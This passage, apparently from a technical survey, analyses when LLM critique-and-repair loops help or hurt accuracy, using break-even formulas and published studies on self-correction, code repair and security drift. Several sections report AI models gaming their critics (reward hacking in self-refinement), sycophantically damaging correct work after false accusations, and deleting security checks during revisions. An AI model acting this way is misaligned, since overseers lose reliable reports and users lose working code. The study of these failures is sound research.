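This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of outputs scored in this way. Accuracy rises if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by 1 − p gives the break-even condition:

c > γ × p ÷ (1 − p)

The multiplier p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of right drafts for every wrong one. It is 3 when 75% of drafts are right and 19 when 95% are. If the repairer spoils 2% of right drafts, it has to correct more than 6% of the wrong ones in the first case, and more than 38% in the second, to raise overall accuracy. When 95% of drafts are right, a repairer that spoils more than 1/19 of the right ones (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong draft.

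The identity ignores miscorrections, which change neither term.

### One loop with two generators

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 90% are right. The critic flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. The repairer fixes 60% of the wrong outputs it receives and damages 15% of the right ones. The second column shows the results for a generator that is right 98% of the time, with the same critic and repairer.

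| | 90% right at first | 98% right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts the critic flags | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong drafts the repairer fixes | 48 | 9.6 |
| Right drafts | 900 | 980 |
| Right drafts the critic flags | 90 | 98 |
| Right drafts the repairer damages | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Net change | +34.5 | −5.1 |

In both columns the correction rate is 48% (0.8 × 0.6) and the corruption rate is 1.5% (0.1 × 0.15). To fix as many drafts as it corrupts, the loop has to correct 13.5% of wrong drafts with the first generator and 73.5% with the second.

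Repair produces a net gain in the first column but also introduces errors. Of the 65.5 outputs that are wrong after repair, 13.5, about a fifth, were right before. In the second column, more than half of the remaining errors are new.

With the better generator, reducing false rejections helps more than raising recall. If the critic caught all 20 wrong drafts, the repairer would fix 12 but break 14.7 correct ones, a net loss of 2.7 outputs. If the critic instead kept its 80% recall and halved its false rejections, the repairer would break only 7.35 correct drafts, and the loop would gain 2.25 outputs. Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall to keep developers using their reviewer. When a pipeline repairs everything the critic flags, a second reason to accept lower recall is that fewer false rejections mean fewer correct drafts broken by repair.

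### Running the loop again

If one round helps, a builder may be tempted to run more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out where this leads. If accuracy is a before a round, it is a × (1 − γ) + (1 − a) × c after it. Accuracy stops changing at the level s where gains and losses cancel out, so that (1 − s) × c = s × γ. Solving for s gives

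s = c ÷ (c + γ)

Each round multiplies the distance from s by 1 − c − γ. After t rounds, then,

accuracy = s − (1 − c − γ)ᵗ × (s − p)

In the example, s is 0.48 ÷ 0.495, or 97.0%.

| Accuracy at first | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 97.0% |

The settling level, s, is also the break-even point for a single round. A round of repair improves drafts if their accuracy starts below 97.0% and makes them worse if it starts above. Because s doesn't depend on the generator, running the loop for many rounds loses the benefit of a better generator. If the repairer never makes a right answer wrong, s is 100%, however rarely it corrects a wrong one.

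The formula assumes that both rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this with eight models on eight datasets. In each of five rounds, they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. They found that curves predicted from a single round closely followed the measured ones, but they didn't test loops with outside feedback.

The assumption is more doubtful in a loop with a separate critic. In the example, the first round leaves 52 of the original errors in place, including 20 that the critic missed. If it missed those because of a blind spot, it will miss them again, so the correction rate will fall in later rounds and accuracy will settle below 97%.

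Reitich tested a similar assumption with two different steps in a row. Mistral, an open model, answered arithmetic problems and pairs of linear equations, then answered again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then checked the result and replaced answers it judged wrong. Reitich measured the rates for each step on one set of problems and combined them to predict the final accuracy on another. When each step had a single pair of rates for all problem types, the prediction for the linear equations was 12 points too high. Using separate rates for each type reduced that error to under 2 points. To predict what a loop will do, a builder should therefore measure it on the kinds of task it will face, in roughly the same mix.

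### GPT-4's eight lost answers

The best-known evidence that revision can do harm is in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again. On 200 grade-school math problems, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 183 after one round and to 178 after two.

We can learn little from these totals about how well GPT-4 repairs its mistakes. Reitich points out that a loss of eight means only that GPT-4 spoiled eight more answers than it corrected. Since nine answers were wrong at first, it corrected between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

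With 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, the multiplier is about 21. The experiment is good evidence that unprompted doubt is dangerous when nearly every answer is right, but very weak evidence that GPT-4 couldn't fix a wrong answer.

In another version, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right. GPT-4 then got 195 answers right. It couldn't change a right answer under this rule, so it must have corrected four of the nine wrong ones. This setup has no direct practical use, since someone with the answer key wouldn't need the model, but it shows that GPT-4 could repair some of its mistakes when an external check kept it from changing right answers.

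A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points over two rounds of review on 1,319 math problems, but it ended with a different answer on about a quarter of them. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant and that a request to review the answer made the model more likely to choose another option. The loss also varied with the wording of the review prompt. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points on math after one round with one prompt and 0.5 points with another.

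### The same correction rate with opposite results

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their own answers to reading questions, grade-school math problems and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 that involved reading.

The table shows five combinations, with the correction rate each one needed to break even.

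| Model and task | Right at first | Corruption rate | Correction rate needed | Actual correction rate | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 17.4% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cause and effect | 66.6% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 40.1% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, math | 79.5% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 1.4% | 8.6% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
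| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 45.6% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

Both Llama models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger one, but it started with so few right answers that its accuracy still rose 25.5 points. The larger model's accuracy fell 1.1 points.

However, some of its 25.5-point gain may only make up for a poor first attempt, by the standard Kamoi and colleagues set for a fair test. The initial score of 17.4% is very low for this model on grade-school math, so the first prompt probably didn't get the best answers the model could give. The 82 combinations also didn't all use the same prompts and settings.

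Zhang tested five revision instructions on the reading questions, using the same first answers from 11 models each time. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful instructions to change the answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones. A critic's tone may therefore affect the corruption rate even when its findings are the same.

### What happens when models repair programs

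Code allows a stricter test because a researcher can run the program before and after the repair. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), Farrag asked six models to judge short Python and Java programs, explain any objection and propose a fix. The programs came from benchmarks that pair a correct version of each program with a buggy one. Farrag then ran the proposed fixes against the strongest public tests.

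Of 3,643 fixes to buggy programs, 3,391 (93.1%) passed the tests. On the two strictest sets of tests, 85.1% passed. The reviewers also proposed 406 edits to programs labelled correct. Of these, 50 failed the tests and 21 didn't run, so 17.5% did damage. Some of the edits that didn't run had renamed a method or changed its return type, which would break any other code that relied on the method.

The 17.5% is a share of the edits, and reviewers proposed edits to only the 16.0% of correct programs that they rejected. The corruption rate across all correct programs was therefore about 2.8% (17.5% × 16.0%). Reviewers rejected 99.2% of the buggy programs, and the correction rate was about 92%. At these rates, a loop that applied every proposed edit would break even if about 97% of programs were correct to begin with.

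Some programs labeled correct were defective, so some of the reviewers' objections to them were justified. Farrag eventually confirmed defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels. With corrected labels, reviewers rejected only 5.9% of correct programs, but excluding the defective programs raised the share of edits that did damage to 28.9% (35 of 121, with a margin of error from 14% to 44%). Multiplying the two rates gives a corruption rate of about 1.7% of correct programs. Repairs therefore look more harmful per edit but less harmful per correct program, and only the rate per correct program belongs in the accounting identity.

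At these rates, a loop given 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would fix about nine and break one or two. If only one program were buggy, the loop would fix about one and break nearly two.

Real loops probably correct far fewer errors than this, because the benchmark's bugs are in short, self-contained functions and the reviewers found nearly all of them. On BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired only 17% to 45% of its own unnoticed mistakes, depending on how much information the message contained. With a correction rate in that range, repair starts to do harm at a lower accuracy.

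#### Adding another model's material

A repairer can also damage a program that nobody has criticized. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that it had written and that passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the request also included material written by Mistral, the model broke 100 (28.0%). The experiment included no failing programs, so it can't measure how many the extra material would have helped to fix.

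Reitich measured both rates on arithmetic problems and found that the result depended on which model helped which. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama 3.2's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. These are small, older models, but the contrast shows why any corruption rate quoted for Llama 3.2 needs a description of the task and what the model was given.

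An explicit false accusation can do much more damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 models as agents in Claude Code. It made sure each agent had correct work, then blamed that work for a later failure. The agents could not check the accusation locally, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. In the worst case, they damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so even after finding the records that supported the original work.

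#### Repairs that add security flaws

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) built a loop to find and repair security flaws. Each of four Claude models wrote programs for 26 requests that tend to produce insecure code. Two *static analyzers*, tools that look for known flaws in code without running it, scanned the programs. A critic model then criticized the code, the generator repaired it, and the analyzers scanned it again. In one version, the generator made repairs using only the critic's findings, with reference material on each type of flaw. In the other, it also saw the analyzers' findings.

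Repair introduced at least one new type of flaw in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the model and version. The total number of flaws still fell, by 42% when the repairer didn't receive the analyzers' findings and by 57% when it did. The 57% may overstate the improvement, since the same analyzers were used both to guide the repairer and to score the result.

Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest drafts, gained least from repair. Without the analyzers' findings, repair reduced its flaws per program from 0.82 to 0.75, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 2.03 to 1.04. Yet the two models introduced new flaws at similar rates. Opus added 67 in 260 programs, or about 0.26 per program, so its repairs must have removed roughly 0.33 per program for a net reduction of 0.07. The new flaws offset nearly four fifths of the flaws removed.

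Surikov calls the 15% to 22% a share of "remediations", but the counts show that it is a share of all 260 programs for each model and version. That includes the 31% to 54% of drafts in which the analyzers had found nothing. A rate based only on the flawed programs could be higher or lower. Surikov also didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a repair that removed a feature along with its flaw would count as a success.

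#### A repair tool without a language model

Rule-based repair tools can introduce new errors too. Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, tested Sorald, a tool that repairs Java code by applying fixed rules. It targets 30 types of violation and removed 97.0% of the 3,529 that an analyzer found in code from Stack Overflow.

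The researchers then scanned the same code for 673 types of violation and found 2,120 new violations. Most concerned style and structure, and 32 were bugs. A manual check confirmed about three quarters of a sample, so the true number is probably closer to 1,600. Tests generated from the original code had a failure rate of 24%, though such tests can also fail when a repair improves the code's behavior.

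Repeating only the original scan would have shown a 97% success rate. Even a reliable outside check won't show what else the repair changed if it covers only the reported problem.

### How often people's repairs go wrong

Human programmers also introduce new bugs when they fix old ones. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks, the share was 39%.

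Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed the incorrect fixes often didn't know the code well enough. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. We can't tell how much their inexperience raised the risk without knowing what share of the correct fixes such developers wrote.

The most widely quoted figure is lower. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, the software consultant Capers Jones says that on average 7% of repairs in the US add a new defect. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a software blog post, quotes another text by Jones that puts the rate above 20% for very complex and poorly structured programs.

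*Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011), a longer account, uses the 7% as an assumption in a worked example, which is weaker support than the figure's popularity suggests. A second example assumes 3.5% for a team with better methods. The first example also has arithmetic errors. It starts with 5,000 defects and goes through four rounds of testing and repair. New defects from the repairs should be added to the defects that remain, but the table subtracts them in three rounds and ignores them in the other. As a result, it shows 613 defects at release, when the stated assumptions give about 835.

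In the same article's table of US averages, defects introduced by repairs make up 8% of all defects but 16% of those that reach customers. This is because companies remove only 70% of repair-introduced defects before release, compared with 85% of defects overall. If these figures are right, errors from repairs are harder to catch than most.

But there are good reasons to doubt the table. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* tracked Jones's "U.S. averages" through presentations from 2000 to 2013 and found every number unchanged. It also quotes Jones's warning that such data is "clearly biased" because very few companies track defects precisely enough. The study of operating systems is better evidence because it examined particular repairs in named systems.

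### Why the rates can't be ranked

These percentages are shares of different things, so we can't use them to judge whether people or models introduce fewer errors when they make repairs.

| Work | What counts as harm | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reitich | A passing program fails after revision | All passing programs | 7.8%, or 28.0% with another model's material |
| Farrag | An edit fails the tests or doesn't run | Edits to programs labelled correct | 17.5% |
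| Surikov | A new type of security flaw appears | All programs, with or without flaws at first | 15% to 22% |
| *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* | The agent damages correct work | Runs with a false accusation | Up to 60% |
| Yin and colleagues | A fix is incorrect | Sampled fixes for bugs found after release | At least 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Jones | A repair adds a new defect | All repairs | About 7% |

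Reitich's figures are already corruption rates. The 60% is too, but only for work that someone wrongly called flawed. Multiplying Farrag's figure by the rate of false rejections gives a corruption rate. Surikov's figure can't be converted into one because it combines programs that had flaws with programs that didn't.

The two human rates measure bad fixes to programs that already had a bug. A rule that scores a whole program as right or wrong counts such a fix as a miscorrection, so it doesn't enter the corruption rate. Farrag's nearest equivalent is how often fixes to buggy programs failed the tests, which was 6.9% overall and 14.9% on the strictest tests. Those figures are in the same range as the human ones, but repairing a planted bug in a short function is much easier than repairing an operating system that people already use. A fair comparison would give people and models the same bugs.

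### Keeping the gains and avoiding the damage

The simplest protection is to keep the draft unless there is evidence that the repair is better. If an outside check caught every harmful repair, the corruption rate would be zero and any correction would be a gain. SCoRe, the training method of Kumar and colleagues, got most of its benefit from reducing harmful repairs.

Farrag tested a practical version of this, a filter designed by Jin and Chen. It runs the draft and the proposed fix on the same inputs. If both always give the same output, or if the fix fails where the draft works, the filter overturns the critic's rejection and keeps the draft. On the Python programs, it overturned 62 of 195 false rejections and cut the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, but the share of buggy programs that got through rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. In 39 of the 62 cases, the fix had made no visible difference,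 so the filter avoided an unnecessary change. In the other 23, the fix failed a test or raised an error where the draft did not, but at least two of those failures came from malformed inputs and don't show that the fix did real damage.

A repairer that can run code may still fail to test the original program. Farrag also had a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 programs, and the agent issued commands in 171 of those reviews. In 168 of those 171, it replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only the rewrite. This can show that the rewrite works, but not that the original was broken. Running the original first, on the input that is supposed to expose the fault, would test the critic's claim before anyone changes the code.

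Another option is to predict which drafts need revision. Zhang trained classifiers to do this from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 80.8% when it never revised, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the classifier chose. But on questions about cause and effect, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it always revised, and stayed at 56.1% when the classifier chose. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, because he can't confirm from the surviving records that the data used to tune the classifiers was separate from the test data.

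A loop that gains accuracy may still be a poor use of computation. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate by criticizing one another's answers, and compared the results with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on grade-school math and voting scored 88.2%. In a writing task from Self-Refine, they found that a clearer first prompt scored 81.8%, and that revising those better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

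The break-even condition treats breaking a correct output and leaving a faulty one unfixed as equally bad. Zhang suggests giving harmful changes more weight where they do more harm. The loop in the 1,000-output example fixes 48 outputs and breaks 13.5, so it stops being worthwhile once breaking a correct output is about 3.6 times as bad as leaving a faulty one unfixed. That ratio may be close to one for a new feature that nobody uses yet, but it could easily be higher than 3.6 for software that people already depend on.

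## Whether the same critic catches the errors a repair introduces

Most loops send repaired work back to the critic, which can then catch the repairer's mistakes. In the 1,000-output example with a generator that is right 90% of the time, the critic flags 170 drafts, and 45.5 of them are wrong after repair. The repairer failed to fix 32 of these and introduced errors into the other 13.5, which had been correct. The critic's second pass catches about 36 of the 45.5 if its recall stays at 80%, and about 18 if its recall falls to 40%.

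The 20 wrong drafts that the critic never flagged also remain. In total, about 29 errors go undetected if recall stays at 80%, and about 47 if it falls to 40%.

### Why the second look may be weaker

The repairer may shape its change to satisfy the critic, because its input includes the critique, which shows what the critic will check. Over several rounds, it can also adapt to what the critic approves. The critic's verdicts may then improve while the work does not, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

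The critic may also recheck only the flaw it named, as when the weather station's critic tries the empty list again and nothing else.

The critic may also miss an error that a repair introduced because it cannot detect that kind of error in any draft. For example, a critic that treats a total of zero as meaning no readings would miss the bug in `if not total` whether it appeared in the first draft or in a repair. Such errors make up a growing share of those that remain, because the repairer only works on errors that the critic reports. A repairer that runs on the same model as the critic may also add more of them.

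These explanations predict different results when someone else does the second review.

| Why the critic misses the error | Same model in a new session | Equally able different model |
|---|---|---|
| The repairer shaped the change to satisfy it | Catches more, unless the change exploits a weakness of the model itself | Catches more |
| It rechecks only the flaw it named | Catches more | Catches about as many as the new session |
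| It can't see errors of this kind | Catches no more | Catches more where its blind spots differ |

The three explanations also make different predictions about the original critic. If repairers learn to get its approval, the gap between that approval and the true quality of the work should grow with each round. If the critic rechecks too narrowly, it should still detect when a repair leaves the flaw it named unfixed. If it tends to miss a certain kind of error, it should miss that error equally often in first drafts and in repairs.

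A good test would place identical errors in first drafts and in repairs and give both to the same critic. We found no study that does this or compares a critic's recall on errors introduced by repairs with its recall on original errors. The 40% in the example is therefore only an illustration, and the available evidence is indirect.

### Judges that have followed the revisions

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, examined whether a critic's scores reflect the quality of the work. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Human graders scored every version with the same rubric, but each grader saw only one version of any essay.

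GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were close to the human scores, but they rose well above them as the rounds went on. The human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share the same weaknesses because they are the same model. But they also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. If the rewritten essays had exploited a general weakness of GPT-3.5, these scores should have been inflated too. Most of the inflation seems to have come from showing the judge the earlier rounds.

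The experiment also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap appeared when both saw one round and grew when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, they had more history in total than when each saw one, but the gap was no longer significant. The gap therefore depended more on whether both roles saw the same history than on how much they saw.

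GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Newer models may show even less of the effect. Essay scores also don't measure what share of errors a critic misses.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Three open models checked step-by-step math solutions. In some runs the conversation already contained the model's own review and repair of a different solution, and in others an unrelated exchange of the same length.

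The earlier review and repair made the models more lenient. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, false rejections were 2.8 to 11.5 points lower than after the unrelated exchange. With the main wording, recall also fell, but only by 0.3 to 1.6 points, compared with a conversation with no earlier exchange. If recall fell by 1.6 points, the critic in the 1,000-output example would miss less than one more of the 45.5 errors.

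The leniency was even useful for these critics. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of one model's false rejections by hand and judged 41 of them simply wrong. In one, the model agreed that a calculation was correct and then objected to it. The result may not hold for every model. The researchers had excluded two models for not responding to changes in framing, and false rejections rose instead on one of them. Because the earlier repair concerned a different problem, the experiment doesn't show how a critic judges a change that it asked for.

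### Errors that survive the first review

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds errors the first one missed. It used the same 30 items and 150 planted errors as Song's study of cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each item in a new session, then reviewed it again. In one version, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's questions and the author's answers. In another, it saw neither. Nobody repaired the items between reviews, so every error the first review missed was still present.

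In both versions, the first review found an average of 2.67 of the five errors in each item, or 53%. A second reviewer given the questions and answers found 0.37 of the remaining 2.33, or 16%, and one that started from nothing found 0.43, or 18%. If the first reviewer's misses had been random, a second reviewer of the same ability would have found about half of the remaining errors. Most of the missed errors were therefore hard for the model to detect, and starting a new session barely helped.

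The second review mostly added false alarms. With the questions and answers, they rose 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per item, and the second round produced about nine for each new error it found. Song suggests that a reviewer who has to report something new will invent errors once the easy ones are gone.

In the original figures, recall rose from 53% to 61%, though it could hardly have fallen, because the count combined the findings of both rounds. Song later described this result inaccurately, in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, as 62% more false positives "without improving recall". In that paper, Song also declines to rely on the earlier paper's conclusions.

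The experiment has other weaknesses. It tested one model on planted errors, and a program matched the findings to those errors, so real defects that had not been planted counted as false alarms. The condition with a second reviewer starting from scratch ran only once per item, while the others ran three times.

A critic can also keep missing the same errors through many rounds of repair. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images. A new session of the same model acted as verifier and judged each answer, and the model then tried again using the verdict and explanation. After five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

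These verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers on a first look (a recall of 29%), so later rounds had few flagged errors to work from. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. The critic's memory of earlier rounds can't explain this. Larger models working on text or code should do better, but a new session won't help them catch errors they would make again either.

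### Correct answers that stay in the loop

A second pass can also wrongly reject good work. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on math, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote its solution in separate steps and judged the result. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and rewrote the solution from there. This repeated until the model approved the answer or could find no faulty step.

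Recall rose from round to round, which suggests the critics did not get worse at spotting errors. But the models became much worse at recognizing correct answers, rejecting a growing share of those still in the loop.

The models' judgment may not have changed. An answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it, so the correct answers that stay are mostly ones it tends to reject, and the wrong answers that stay are easier for it to identify as wrong. This selection alone could produce both trends, and the experiment can't show how much of them it explains.

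The same selection occurs in the 1,000-output example. Of the 170 drafts the critic flagged, 76.5 were right and stayed right after repair, and the repairer fixed another 48, so 124.5 are now right. If the critic's second verdicts are independent of its first, it falsely rejects 10% of these, or about 12. If it instead rejects all 76.5 again, along with 10% of the 48, it makes about 81 false rejections.

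The next table shows what a second repair would do if the repairer again fixes 60% of the wrong outputs it receives and damages 15% of the right ones.

| Second pass | Outputs fixed | Outputs broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 12 false rejections | 22 | 2 | +20 |
| 40% recall, 12 false rejections | 11 | 2 | +9 |
| 80% recall, 81 false rejections | 22 | 12 | +10 |
| 40% recall, 81 false rejections | 11 | 12 | −1 |

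Repeating the old false rejections costs about as much as halving recall. If both happen, the second round does slightly more harm than good.

Across all rounds, Samanta and colleagues' loop corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of initially right ones. They describe this as fixing more than it breaks, but the first percentage is a share of the wrong answers and the second a share of the right ones. By the break-even rule, these rates raise accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of answers are right at first.

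### Security over ten rounds

Errors can build up over many rounds if no check in the loop catches them. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten C and Java programs that had passed security checks and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row. They repeated this with four kinds of prompt, which asked for more speed, more features, better security or just an improvement, producing 400 revised programs.

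Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Prompts that asked for better security led to 38 new vulnerabilities, compared with 158 for prompts that asked for features. But only 27% of the security rounds made the code safer, and most of those were among the first three rounds.

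Shukla and colleagues found the vulnerabilities with static analyzers and manual review, but GPT-4o never saw the findings, and the loop had no separate critic. The experiment therefore shows what repeated revision can do without review, but it doesn't test what a critic misses. The researchers recommend at most three consecutive rounds of revision before a person reviews the code.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o on 96 chains of ten revisions each. In 43.7% of the chains, the static analyzer Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. When the prompts explicitly asked GPT-4o to harden the code, the share was still 28.6%. (That doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 24 chains that should have used those prompts, so the breakdown is less reliable than the total.)

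They then compared several protections on a newer and smaller model, GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5, which took no part in the loop, reviewed the code before and after each chain for weakened defenses that Semgrep has no rule for. The table shows the share of chains that got worse by each measure.

| Check inside the loop | More serious vulnerabilities, by Semgrep | More hidden security flaws, by Claude |
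|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| The model criticizes and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |

Self-criticism made almost no difference. Using Semgrep as a check necessarily removed every increase in flaws that Semgrep could measure, but it left many that only the Claude reviewer found. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. Semgrep reported nothing because the remaining database query was still written in a safe form. In another case, the model replaced specific error handling with a block that silently ignored every error.

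Chen and colleagues suggest that passing Semgrep led the model to make riskier changes, since hidden flaws were more common with Semgrep than with no checker. But hidden flaws appeared in about 20 chains out of 96 with Semgrep, compared with 12 without a checker, and that difference could be due to chance. The count also depends on one reviewing model's judgment. The deleted function does show that a critic reading only the latest version can miss the removal of a check, because nothing in the new code shows that the old code had one.

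### Improving the second review

#### Showing the critic its earlier findings

Lin and colleagues do this in *Procedura*, their system for building 3D models. In one example, a model of an armed buggy, the number of serious problems fell from four to two over two edits, and the critic noted in the next round that the equipment at the rear was still too low. Removing the whole repair stage lowered the average quality score from 0.828 to 0.800. They didn't test the critic without its list, so the list's separate effect is unknown.

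Song's experiment offers a partial comparison. Second reviewers who saw the earlier questions and answers ended with fewer false alarms than those who did not (8.5 per item compared with 9.7), but they found slightly fewer new errors. The earlier exchange also distracted some of them. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers rather than of the document.

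Song therefore suggests giving the reviewer a structured summary of earlier findings instead of the conversation. This might also avoid the inflated scores that Pan and colleagues saw when author and judge shared a history, though neither experiment tested it.

#### Bringing in a new critic

Whether a new critic helps depends on why the old one fails. A new session was enough to bring GPT-3.5's essay scores back in line with human scores, but it did little to help catch the errors that Claude Opus 4.6 had missed or to improve models' judgments of medical images.

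Using a different model for the second review may catch more errors. In Song's later experiment, two self-reviews in a row found 53 of the 150 planted errors, while a self-review followed by a review from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 77. The gain may not come only from changing the model, because GPT-5.4 also worked in a new session and may be a better reviewer.

Since a new critic lacks the history of earlier rounds, a builder could have the original critic confirm its own findings and a new one read the whole program. This requires an extra review and, judging by Song's results, will bring more false alarms.

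#### Keeping edits small

Large repairs give a critic more to check. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a bug in a program that turns messages from a device into position records. The correct repair was a single check that enough data remained before the program read the device's status, but a language model added six checks. When a message was cut short, one of these checks made the program skip reading the time field without advancing past it, so the program read part of the time as the status and produced a wrong record. The tests still passed because none covered a message cut off at that point.

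It is less clear how much limiting the size of edits would help in general, since a long edit can be harmless and a one-line edit can delete an important check. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a program's complexity was associated with a 14.3% increase in vulnerabilities. But Chen and colleagues found only weak correlations, between 0.07 and 0.16, between the amount of code changed and the growth in vulnerabilities.

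#### Rolling back bad repairs

If a repair fails a check, the loop can return to the previous version. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the system that Chen and colleagues built, combines this with a limit on edits and a list of code that the repairer must preserve:

1. One agent lists the parts of the program that protect its security, such as functions that validate input.
2. Another agent writes the requested change.
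3. A gate rejects the change if it fails a test, adds a vulnerability that Semgrep can detect, changes too many lines or removes a protected part.
4. After a rejection, the agent can try again with a report of what went wrong. If it runs out of attempts, the system restores the last accepted version.

With this system, the Claude reviewer found more hidden flaws than at the start in 2.1% of chains, compared with 12.5% without protection. As a tradeoff, the agents completed only 77% of the requested changes. Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, but those comparisons cover only the vulnerabilities that Semgrep can detect, so we can't tell whether the drop in hidden flaws came from the rollback, the limit on edits or the list of protected code.

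Rollback also needs a check that fails when the repair is wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined repairs to programs after 60 documented changes in the software they run on. The original release check accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one test input for an edge case mentioned in the release notes cut this to 6.5%. Without seeing the program, the language model GPT-5.6-luna wrote inputs that worked nearly as well, but two models that ran locally did not. GPT-5.6-luna's own wrong programs were rarer than the other models', but the edge-case input caught few of them.

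#### Asking a narrower question

When there is no test to run, a critic can still look for a specific fact that would settle whether an answer is correct. Jin and colleagues built a procedure for doing this with medical images. After the verifier accepts an answer, a new session answers the same question without access to the first answer. The model then writes a question about a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers. Another session looks for that detail without access to either answer, and its report determines whether the acceptance stands.

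In the five-round loop, the share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at some point fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost unchanged from the start, while ordinary review had lowered it to 38.6%. The procedure prevented that decline but corrected few answers overall.

#### Leaving fewer errors to catch

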